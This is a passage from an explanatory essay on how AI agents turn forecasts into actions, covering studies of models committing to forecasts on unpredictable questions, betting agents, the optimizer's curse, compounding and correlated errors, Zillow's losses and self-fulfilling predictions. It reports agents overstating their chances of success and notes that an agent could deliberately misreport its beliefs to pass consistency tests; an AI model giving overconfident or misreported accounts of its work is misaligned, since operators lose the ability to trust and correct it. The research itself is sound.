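Seeing the full panel of data made the models much more likely to give the client a forecast, but moved their probabilities only slightly further from 50%. The average distance was 4.7 points when the models saw only the question and 7.7 points when they saw the full panel.

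In a further experiment on 24 market events, Aggarwal found that models committed about as often when the data came from the wrong date. They committed 24.5% of the time when they saw a short display with a few figures, 37.6% when they saw a full panel of real figures, and 36.8% when every number on the full panel was replaced with one from another date. The models had no way to notice the substitution, but the real numbers didn't help predict the price either, so the models seem to have responded to the panel's professional appearance.

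It is debatable how bad this behaviour is. Answering "52%" to a question that is nearly a coin toss is reasonable, and some clients would find it more useful than a refusal. If only probabilities at least 15 percentage points from 50% count as commitment, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%.

Still, anyone who relied on these forecasts would have done badly. With the full panel, their Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always answering 50%. When the models gave a 55–65% chance of a rise, the price rose only 35% of the time. Some of that may be bad luck. There were only 40 cases, and the models mostly followed recent trends and agreed with one another 90% of the time, so the same market reversals would have made nearly all of them wrong.

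The models also varied widely around the average. Most of the response to the full panels came from Anthropic's three models. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, committed 4% of the time with the short display and 63% with the full panel of real data. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma committed at least 88% of the time with every display. Four models never committed, although one mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software couldn't read.

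The same model also behaved differently on different sets of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 46% of the full panels in this experiment but on none in a later set about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose from 12.5% to 86%. An operator who tested an agent on one kind of question would therefore learn little about how it would behave on another.

In the later set, the AI models committed most often on questions about rain ten days ahead, 56% of the time. Aggarwal considers this the weakest evidence, because the panel included a chance of rain from real weather models, which have some skill at that range. An AI model that was given a 24% chance of rain and answered 24% may have responded appropriately. Aggarwal couldn't check this without a record of whether it rained.

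### A fix that depends on the format

The models could usually identify unpredictable questions when asked. When Aggarwal told them to classify the question before acting, commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%.

Aggarwal also trained a small model on 540 made-up cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. After training, the model never committed on the original 40 cases, but it still answered questions that the data on the panel could settle.

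The training worked reliably only when the required format gave the model room to reason. When a prompt asked for only a decision and a probability, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the training run. On unpredictable questions, the model still avoided committing in most runs, but often by starting a web search that couldn't help. In one run of a variant trained on 24 fewer cases, the model committed on all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and weather, with probabilities an average of 18.5 points from 50%. This matters in practice because software that acts on an agent's output often needs a short answer in a fixed format.

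RiskEval and Aggarwal's study both treat declining as safe. Declining may be unsafe at a dam, so an agent trained to decline readily could be as dangerous there as one that acts too readily. Aggarwal leaves such cases to future work.

### Closer agreement in medical decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a closer match between probabilities and actions in simplified diagnosis tasks. The researchers gave each model facts about a patient and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

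Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only 40 of them. If the 30% reflects everything relevant that the model found in their records, those 40 patients should have the disease no more often than the other 60. If they have it more often, the model used information in its diagnoses that its stated probability left out.

Every model failed this test in all four medical settings, but the strongest ones failed by a small margin. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability to predict illness reduced the squared error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Another test was whether decisions shifted towards diagnosis as the stated probability rose. Of 16 combinations of model and medical setting, nine clearly passed, one clearly failed, and six were borderline.

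These results don't contradict RiskEval, because Yamin and colleagues deliberately assumed nothing about how bad each mistake would be. A model that diagnosed an illness only when it put the probability above 90% could pass both of their tests, even if the stakes justified a threshold of 5%. RiskEval specified how bad each mistake would be and checked whether the models used the right threshold.

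Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models are consistent and how they respond to costs. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, working out players' secret roles in the game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They used some of its answers to estimate a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict its other answers.

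For highly capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80–95% of the time. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power that the researchers got from all the other answers combined.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same stakes in different ways. For example, they told a model to act if the probability was above 10%, said that missing a real case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins nine points or loses one. All three imply a threshold of 10%. They show the thresholds of three models. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the correct thresholds, and its thresholds changed little with the wording. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet.

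GPT-5.6 Terra may have done better partly because it is newer than the models in RiskEval. The kind of choice may matter too. Smolin and Wilder's models chose between two options that both completed the task, whereas RiskEval required models to leave a question unanswered. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep habit of answering, and some fairly recent models in Aggarwal's tests had trouble declining. If that explanation is right, an agent could weigh costs well when deciding whether to open a gate but still be bad at recognising when to pass the decision to an engineer. None of these studies compares the two kinds of choice in the same model, and none includes the most capable models released in autumn 2026.

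### Is the stated probability a real belief?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from its real confidence. If so, its decision to answer could be more rational than it looks. But to justify answering almost everything at a penalty of 100, a model would actually have to be 99% sure of answers that were often wrong.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for beliefs inside three openly available models playing games. They trained simple statistical tools, called probes, to estimate hidden facts, such as which card an opponent held, from a model's internal activity. In four of five tests, the probes' estimates were more accurate than the answers the model gave when asked. In a simple repeated game, choosing the best move given the probe's estimate would have earned more on average than the model's actual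 play in about 95% of games.

The models therefore contained useful information that they didn't fully use. This information may not have been a belief, because the researchers trained the probes to find the truth rather than whatever was guiding the model. When they altered the internal activity to represent a different opponent, the model's play in the repeated game moved in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the information had some influence on its choices.

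*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) found even weaker links between stated beliefs and actions in three smaller models playing card and board games. The models chose a best move for their own stated belief 39–53% of the time, compared with 36–38% by chance. The researchers asked for the belief separately from the move, so a mismatch could mean that the model ignored its stated belief or acted on a different one it never stated. Yamin and colleagues warn that their tests have a similar limit, since a sophisticated agent could pass them while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

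An operator can avoid much of this problem by having ordinary software turn the stated probability into an action. The agent then has no separate choice that could contradict its forecast, and the operator mainly needs to know whether its stated probabilities are calibrated. However, this discards any useful information that would have affected the agent's choice but not its stated probability. Yamin and colleagues' results suggest that this loss is small for the strongest models, at least in simple diagnosis. Someone also has to decide in advance how bad each outcome would be, which is easy in a game with points but much harder when operating a dam.

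### Agents that bet

Profit from betting is a poor measure of forecasting skill, even though betting seems like a natural test of whether an agent can use its own forecasts, since the price defines the stakes exactly. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, its price is 70 cents, and the true probability is 72%. A forecaster who estimates 69% will bet against the event and lose two cents per contract on average. One who estimates 80% will buy the contract and gain two cents on average, even though that forecast is much less accurate. To profit, a forecaster needs an estimate on the right side of the price, just as the plant needs its forecast to be on the right side of the threshold.

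The M6 competition, which ran from 2022 to early 2023, measured both forecasting and investment skill. Teams forecast the relative performance of 100 shares and funds over each of twelve four-week periods and chose how to invest in them. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) found no clear connection between the two sets of results. The best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios, and the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts. Even among the top teams, forecasting rank explained only about 10% of the variation in investment rank. However, one year of returns depends heavily on luck, and only 23% of those teams beat a simple forecasting benchmark, so most had little forecasting skill to turn into profit.

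AI agents have had similar trouble making money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its starting money. Models that did more research did no better. On Polymarket, where the same models traded for only the last four weeks but could choose from far more markets, they lost an average of 1.1%. The losses don't show whether the models forecast badly or made poor use of good forecasts.

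*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) simulated trades by seven models using Polymarket prices and news from one week in February. MiMo-V2-Flash made 17.6% and Gemini 3 Flash made 6.2%, while the other five lost money despite stating high confidence. The betting rule may partly explain the losses, because it discarded any trade with stated confidence below 60% and otherwise set the stake by confidence alone. A model that was 90% confident would stake $9 whether the contract cost 20 cents or 89 cents, although the bet at 20 cents would be far better. A few large wins on unlikely events also strongly affected the results, so a different week might have produced different winners.

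*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) separates forecasting from trading more directly by keeping the forecaster the same and changing only the trading method. Explicit rules for choosing bets, setting their size and limiting risk improved the results, although the sample was modest. As in RiskEval, the same probabilities led to better outcomes when a rule outside the model turned them into actions. Some models may already do fairly well with simpler methods, since *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports small calibration errors and promising market returns for many of the models it tested.

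Companies that specialise in AI forecasting report much larger profits. One founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another reported beating the stock market by 25% with investments designed to cancel out general market movements. Alexander believes them, but these are the founders' own accounts, and companies whose systems lost money have little reason to say so.

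Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that the systems forecast better than the best people. Alexander points out that an AI system can search for mispriced contracts and bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours to find and analyse one. The first founder also said the system couldn't repeat its success, because it had already taken most of the easy profits.

Turning $35 into $2 million in seven months means doubling the money about every two weeks. Growth that fast usually requires betting a large share of the account, which is a reasonable risk with $35 because the owner can easily replace it. An agent that has learned to make money this way may forecast very well and still be a bad choice to run a dam, where one failed gamble could destroy a town.

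## How does a small error grow once systems act on it?

An agent that never gambles its whole account can still do far more damage than the error in any one forecast would suggest. A wrong probability at the chemical plant costs money only when it changes that day's decision. The error grows when an agent picks the best-looking of thousands of options, builds each step of a plan on the last, or works alongside many other agents that can each act alone or all make the same mistake at once.

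### Choosing the option that looks best

Suppose a trading agent estimates the profit on 100 possible trades, all of which are worth nothing. Its estimates are unbiased (correct on average), but their random errors have a standard deviation of $1,000. The agent makes the trade with the highest estimate. The probability that all 100 estimates are less than $2,000 too high is about 0.977¹⁰⁰, or 10%, so there is about a 90% chance that the estimate for the chosen trade is at least $2,000 too high. On average, the agent overestimates the profit on the trade it chooses by about $2,500.

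Smith and Winkler described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It gets worse with more options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures, in which the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. With 10,000 options it would be about 3.85.

The option with the highest estimate is overestimated on average even when the options aren't equally good. Its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so it is overestimated by at least as much as the best option, whose error averages zero. The overestimate shrinks only slowly as the differences between options grow. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, but the average overestimate is still 0.54 standard deviations. Smith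 and Winkler originally reported this figure as 0.22 and corrected it in 2007.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with what similar options have been worth in the past. Suppose the true profits on trades of this kind average m, with a standard deviation of τ, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of σ. If both follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the best guess at the true profit behind an estimate V:

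m + (V − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Suppose true profits average zero with a standard deviation of $1,000, and the errors in the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of $2,000. The agent should then expect to make one fifth of the profit it estimates for a trade. The best-looking of 100 trades will have an estimated profit of about $5,600, but the agent should expect to make only about $1,100. If the fees are $2,000, it should not make the trade.

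When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction can only change whether the best-looking trade is worth making. When some are more reliable than others, it can also change which trade looks best. In a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a reader imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box has a very accurate label of 50. The other nine have noisy labels, the highest of which is 60, but each contains 45 coins, so choosing the box with the highest label yields fewer coins than choosing the one with the accurate label.

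Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian method requires someone to know how the true values and the errors vary. A company with many past cases can estimate this. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a Bayesian correction tested at Meta reduced bias more than existing methods did. An agent in a market with no history would have to guess how the values and errors vary.

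Calibrated forecasts already include this correction if the agent chooses by the forecast alone. If events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, that remains roughly true when 70% is the day's highest forecast. But a trading agent usually looks for the widest gap between its forecast and the market price. Contracts it gives a 70% chance might pay out 70% of the time overall but only 50% of the time when they cost 40 cents, because other traders often know something the agent doesn't. An agent that scans hundreds of markets for the largest gaps will therefore find many of its own worst errors.

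People used to limit this effect without any formula. The effect is much smaller when an executive compares four proposals than when software compares 10,000, and most executives are suspicious of a proposal that promises ten times the usual return.

### Building each step on the last

An agent usually needs several steps to carry out a plan. If ten independent steps each have a 95% chance of success, the whole plan has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). If the true chance for each step is only 90%, the plan has a 35% chance, so an error of five percentage points per step becomes an error of 25 points for the whole plan.

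Multiplying like this is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of steps that don't. Suppose two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A forecast of 50% for each step is calibrated, and multiplying gives 25%, but the plan works half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, multiplying still gives 25%, but the plan never works.

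In practice, mistakes seem to cluster. Lin and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt simulated household tasks 512 times, and counted a step as wrong if it took the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gave a 49% chance of no mistakes in the first 20 steps, but the actual figure was 62%. Similarly, a real agent whose steps each succeed 90% of the time would probably complete ten in a row more often than the 35% that multiplication gives.

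Overconfidence about each step did more harm than the clustering. In another of their experiments, the model's stated confidence in single answers was off by 16 to 20 percentage points on average. Multiplying its confidence in four answers gave forecasts that were off by 36 to 53 points. A second model, trained on past results to combine the same numbers, removed most of that error, so an operator with enough completed runs can correct much of it.

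The household agent seldom completed its task after making a mistake. In runs with a mistake, the first came about a third of the way through, when the agent's confidence in what it was doing averaged 86%. In 60% of those runs, the agent later got as close to its goal as it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of them succeeded. In the last ten of the 50 steps allowed, the agent overestimated its chance of completing the task by 42 percentage points. Successful runs tended to finish early, so most of the runs still going were failing, and the agent didn't lower its forecasts to match.

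A stronger model can be worse calibrated. On 300 questions that required looking things up, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 66% for an older, smaller model, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large. Search tools may contribute to the problem, since *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) attributes severe overconfidence in agents that use them to noise in the information they retrieve.

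Watching an agent's confidence may not reveal early enough that it is failing for an operator to stop it. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on long research tasks and compared randomly chosen pairs of runs, one successful and one failed. The agent's final confidence was higher in the successful run about 85% of the time. Halfway through, no measure of confidence identified the successful run more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason is that the agents often changed direction, an average of 8.5 times per run on one set of tasks, so their early confidence often concerned a line of search that they later dropped.

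Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish, then starting again if its final confidence is low. This suits research, where a failed attempt wastes only time and computing. An agent that has already placed orders or moved money can't simply start again.

Final confidence can also be far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models judged finished attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks.

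| Model family | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini | 77% | 22% |
| Claude | 61% | 27% |

Confidence was high for both successes and failures. An adversarial version of the review gave the best-calibrated estimates. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) instead trains a simple model to estimate the chance of success from features of the entire run. This model beat strong alternatives on eight benchmarks.

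Uncertainty can also be lost when one agent passes its work to another. A planning agent that rates two suppliers almost equally still sends the purchasing agent a single order, which looks as definite as any other. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. In their tests, passing on a signal of the first agent's uncertainty made the next agent less overconfident with every model they used.

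Having one agent check the others' work helps too. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of agents working separately amplified errors in their working records by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central coordinator checked the work. These figures don't translate directly into failed tasks. Compared with a single agent, groups with a coordinator did 81% better at financial analysis, but every type of group did 39–70% worse at planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before.

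In an office, a person who received an odd order could phone the sender to check it. Every reader of an intelligence report could tell that the analyst had doubts, even from the vague wording that Sherman Kent disliked.

### When any one agent can act

Suppose agents at ten companies find the same flaw in some widely used software. Any of them can publish it, but publishing would do more harm than good. If each agent has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Adding more agents can outweigh making each one more careful. With 100 agents that each have only a 1% chance of making this mistake, the chance that the flaw becomes public rises to about 63%.

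*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this happens even when every agent cares only about the common good. The agent with the most mistaken view of the benefits decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

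An agent could correct for this in the same way it would correct the estimated profit on its best-looking trade. If nine others know about the flaw and have kept quiet, the agent's judgment that it should publish is probably wrong. But the agent would have to know that the others exist, and that they considered publishing and decided against it.

Requiring agreement is simpler. If two of the ten agents had to favour publication, the chance of a harmful publication would fall from 40% to about 9%. If six had to, it would be about three in a million. But the rule would also stop an agent that is right from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission has usually turned out well, and cites Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history doesn't clearly support their principle.

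The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular action than in general. Suppose any of ten counsellors at Camp Mystic could have started an evacuation, and each would independently have raised a false alarm on 5% of stormy nights. The camp would have walked uphill unnecessarily on about 40% of those nights. The campers would have lost a lot of sleep, but that is still much better than needing six counsellors to agree to evacuate on the night of the flood. Publishing a dangerous flaw is different because nobody can take it back.

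People are often reluctant to act alone because they fear blame, as the water managers did, and many ask a colleague before doing anything drastic. These habits prevent some good actions as well as bad ones. An agent will have neither habit unless its developers build in something similar.

### When the agents share their mistakes

Requiring several agents to agree works well only if they make different mistakes. If ten agents run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, requiring them to agree prevents no more errors than relying on one.

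| Agents that must favour publication | Harmful publication, independent errors | Harmful publication, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 40% | 5% |
| Two | 9% | 5% |
| Six | 0.0003% | 5% |

If any agent can act alone, identical errors are safer than independent ones, because ten copies of one model have only one chance to be wrong instead of ten. But if the agents must vote before acting, identical errors remove nearly all the protection that voting was supposed to provide.

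Averaging forecasts also helps less when their errors are correlated. If ten forecasts have errors of the same typical size σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10). With independent errors this is 0.32σ, so averaging removes about two thirds of the error. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.74σ, which is no better than averaging two independent forecasts. Adding a million more forecasts with the same correlation would reduce it only to 0.71σ.

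Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, where wrong answers to most questions were less likely to match by chance, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

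Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. The models are also old by now, but if the pattern has continued as accuracy has improved, today's best models would make even more similar mistakes. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports a related problem among agents that talk to one another. Groups of large models reached almost complete consensus and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent.

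Models that share errors are also less useful for checking each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves. If both models make the same mistake, the grader marks it as correct. A dam operator who asks a second language model to review the first one's flood forecast may therefore learn less than they would from a physical weather model, even if the physical model has a worse average score.

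Another experiment simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got no interview, although some of them may have been unsuitable. If every employer used the same model, 75% would get none. Employers still shouldn't choose a worse model just to be different, because in a further simulation they hired the best people when they used the newest models, which were more accurate but also more alike.

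Shared mistakes can make losses arrive together without changing the average loss. Suppose ten lenders each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year because their model is wrong. The average number of failures is half a lender per year, whether or not they use the same model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If they share a model, that chance is 5%, and ten failures at once could overwhelm an economy that could easily absorb one.

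There are some signs that AI traders make the same errors. The models in Aggarwal's market tests usually agreed with one another, and all six models that traded on Kalshi in *Prediction Arena* lost money over the same period. The six could have made different mistakes, so their losses don't prove that their errors coincided. But if such agents managed much of a market and shared a mistaken forecast, they would all try to sell at once, which is one reason exchanges sometimes pause trading.

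Human traders and lenders also copy one another, as happens in bubbles. But they have read different things and respond at different speeds, so some will usually be slow to copy a mistake.

### Zillow's automatic offers

Zillow, an American property website, ran into several of these problems when it started buying houses. Its Zillow Offers business used software to estimate what a house would sell for a few months later, offered the owner cash based on that forecast, and planned to repair and resell the house.

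The owners then decided which offers to accept. An owner who knew the basement was damp would gladly accept an offer that didn't account for it. Suppose every house is worth $400,000, and the offers are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of $20,000. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that, the company buys half the houses and overpays by an average of about $16,000.

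Now suppose the housing market slows and every forecast is $20,000 too high.

| | Unbiased forecasts | Forecasts $20,000 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Houses bought per 100 offers | 50 | 84 |
| Average overpayment | $16,000 | $26,000 |
| Total overpayment | $0.8 million | $2.2 million |

An error of 5% in the forecasts nearly triples the total overpayment, because the company pays too much for each house and also buys more houses. A real company can recover some of the overpayment through fees, and some owners will accept less for a quick sale. But buying more houses doesn't average out the error, because the same slowdown affects them all.

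In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses. It took a $304 million write-down for that quarter because it had paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for. In November it announced it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected. The house-buying business lost $881 million in 2021.

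The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow had raised its offers earlier that year to buy houses faster, and had limited how far its pricing staff could change the algorithm's figures. Those staff might not have improved the forecasts overall, but the sales planners that Fildes and Goodwin studied helped most when they lowered a forecast. A rule that let Zillow's staff lower offers but not raise them would have countered sellers' tendency to accept the offers that were too high. Managers chose to buy faster, so the algorithm wasn't the only cause of the loss, and Zillow has not published how much each contributed.

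A company in this position can get a warning without a better forecast by tracking how many owners accept its offers. In the example above, that share rises from 50% to 84% when the forecasts become too high. The rise could also mean that more people want a quick sale, but if software responds by buying more houses before anyone has found the cause, it may be treating its own mistake as a success.

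## Can a forecast tell an agent what its own action will do?

Zillow's software forecast what a house would sell for, but the company needed to know what it would sell for if the owner accepted the offer. An agent that acts on forecasts can confuse three questions:

- What will happen? (Will the river flood tomorrow?)
- What will happen in the cases where someone takes the action? (How often does the river flood on days when the operator opens the gate?)
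- What will the action cause? (How much would opening the gate tomorrow change the chance of a flood?)

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) write the three answers as P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone sets X instead of just observing it. AI forecasters' good results on settled questions are mostly for P(Y), the probability that something will happen.

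### When opening the gate seems to cause floods

Suppose a dam's records cover 1,000 days, 100 of them stormy. The operator usually opens the gate when a storm is coming. Opening it cuts the chance of a flood that day from 50% to 20%. Floods never happen on calm days.

| | Gate open | Gate shut |
|---|---|---|
| Stormy days | 18 floods in 90 days (20%) | 5 floods in 10 days (50%) |
| Calm days | 0 floods in 10 days | 0 floods in 890 days |
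| All days | 18 floods in 100 days (18%) | 5 floods in 900 days (0.6%) |

The bottom row is accurate, but an agent that chose the action with the lower figure would never open the gate. The river would then flood on 50 days in every 1,000 instead of 23.

Floods are common on days with the gate open because storms cause floods and also lead the operator to open the gate. Statisticians call a shared cause like this a confounder. Comparing stormy days only with other stormy days corrects for it, but only if the records include everything that influenced both the operator and the river. If the operator also opened the gate after worried phone calls from upstream that nobody recorded, the comparison could still mislead.

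Shutting down the chemical plant has no effect on the sea, so one probability was enough there. When an action changes the outcome, the threshold rule needs both p₀, the chance of a flood if the agent does nothing, and p₁, the chance if it acts. A forecast that gives only one probability isn't enough to decide. Acting is worthwhile when (p₀ − p₁) × L is greater than C. On a stormy day at this dam the difference is 30 percentage points, so opening the gate is worthwhile if it costs less than 30% of the damage from a flood.

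### Why asthma seemed to protect people

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

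Another program in the project produced rules that people could read, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The forecast was right about what would happen under the usual care. But if a hospital had used it to decide which patients to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that made their risk low.

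The neural network had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The team knew how to correct it for asthma but rejected it because nobody could see what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive care, the network might have rated them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression because they could change its weight for asthma directly.

Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 pneumonia patients with a newer method that graphs how each fact about a patient affects the predicted risk. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that those patients also got earlier or more intensive care.

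Testing such a model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the danger, because those patients would have had the same care. Removing asthma from the model would probably make it look slightly less accurate. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the original model is correct for an insurer and needs fixing only before doctors use it to choose treatment.

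### Forecasts that change the outcome

The asthma forecast would have become wrong once hospitals acted on it, but other forecasts come true because people act on them. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

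Developers usually deal with changing outcomes by retraining the model on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model a stable point if it best fits the outcomes its use produces, so retraining would return the same model.

They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If the forecast is 70%, the chance of heads is 74%. Raising the forecast to 74% raises the chance to 74.8%, and further corrections settle at 75%. At this stable point, the forecast is calibrated because it matches the chance of heads it produces.

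The calibrated forecast still doesn't have the best score. A forecast of 83% would make the coin land heads about 77% of the time. That forecast is badly calibrated, but its expected Brier score is 0.183, better than the calibrated forecast's 0.188, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. Training a forecaster to score well on outcomes it can influence may therefore reward it for pushing their probabilities toward 0 or 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can also be far from the best model, and in one example retraining leads to the model with the largest possible error.

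Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the forecast has a small enough effect on outcomes and the measure of error meets certain conditions. A threshold rule can easily break the first requirement, because a tiny change in the forecast can switch the action. Suppose software opens the dam's gate whenever the forecast is above 30%, and developers retrain the forecaster every year:

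1. In the first year, the forecast for stormy days is 50%, so the gate opens on all of them. Floods follow only 20% of the storms.
2. The retrained forecaster gives stormy days 20%, so the gate stays shut. Floods follow 50% of the storms.
3. Retraining raises the forecast to 50% again, and the gate reopens.

Each year the forecaster learns correctly from the year before, but the town still goes unprotected every second year. People can make the same mistake without software. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that leads to drastic public-health measures and then seems to have been wrong.

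### Doing harm and still passing the test

The dam's operators would notice the floods in the second year, but a harmful forecast can be harder to detect when the harm makes it look more accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the longest expected survival.

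Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the very patients it could help. Suppose there are equal numbers of each kind of patient, and radiotherapy extends life only for those with fast-growing tumours:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
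| Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | 40% | 20% |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months, but the model's accuracy improves. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the policy was a success.

A hospital also can't assume that a rising AUC is a warning. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider four situations, which differ in whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and whether it now treats the patients with the best or the worst outlook. A rise in AUC means harm in two of them and benefit in the other two. They suggest that this could change how people interpret the poor results of Epic's sepsis model. If nurses had treated flagged patients early enough to prevent sepsis, most of the remaining cases would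 have been ones the model missed. They don't show that this happened.

Their result on calibration is a bigger problem for automatic action. If a model is calibrated on past patients and still calibrated after doctors start using it to choose treatment, using it has not changed anyone's outcome. Either the treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. The proof covers simple cases in which the hospital had previously treated everyone or no one, but the reason applies more widely. A useful action changes how often the outcome occurs, so the old probabilities are no longer right. For example, the dam's flood forecasts can stay calibrated after the gate begins opening only if opening it doesn't prevent floods. This doesn't apply to the plant's forecasts, because they are about the sea, which the plant's actions don't affect.

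An agent that learns from its own results can therefore mistake a flood it prevented for a false alarm, or a death it caused for a correct forecast. More data of the same kind won't help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best remedy is to give the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then compare how their patients fare.

### Do any decisions need only a prediction?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) discuss the gap between predicting and deciding as part of a much broader critique in *Against Predictive Optimization*. "Predictive optimization" is their term for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely, including the Allegheny child-welfare score and software used for hiring and lending.

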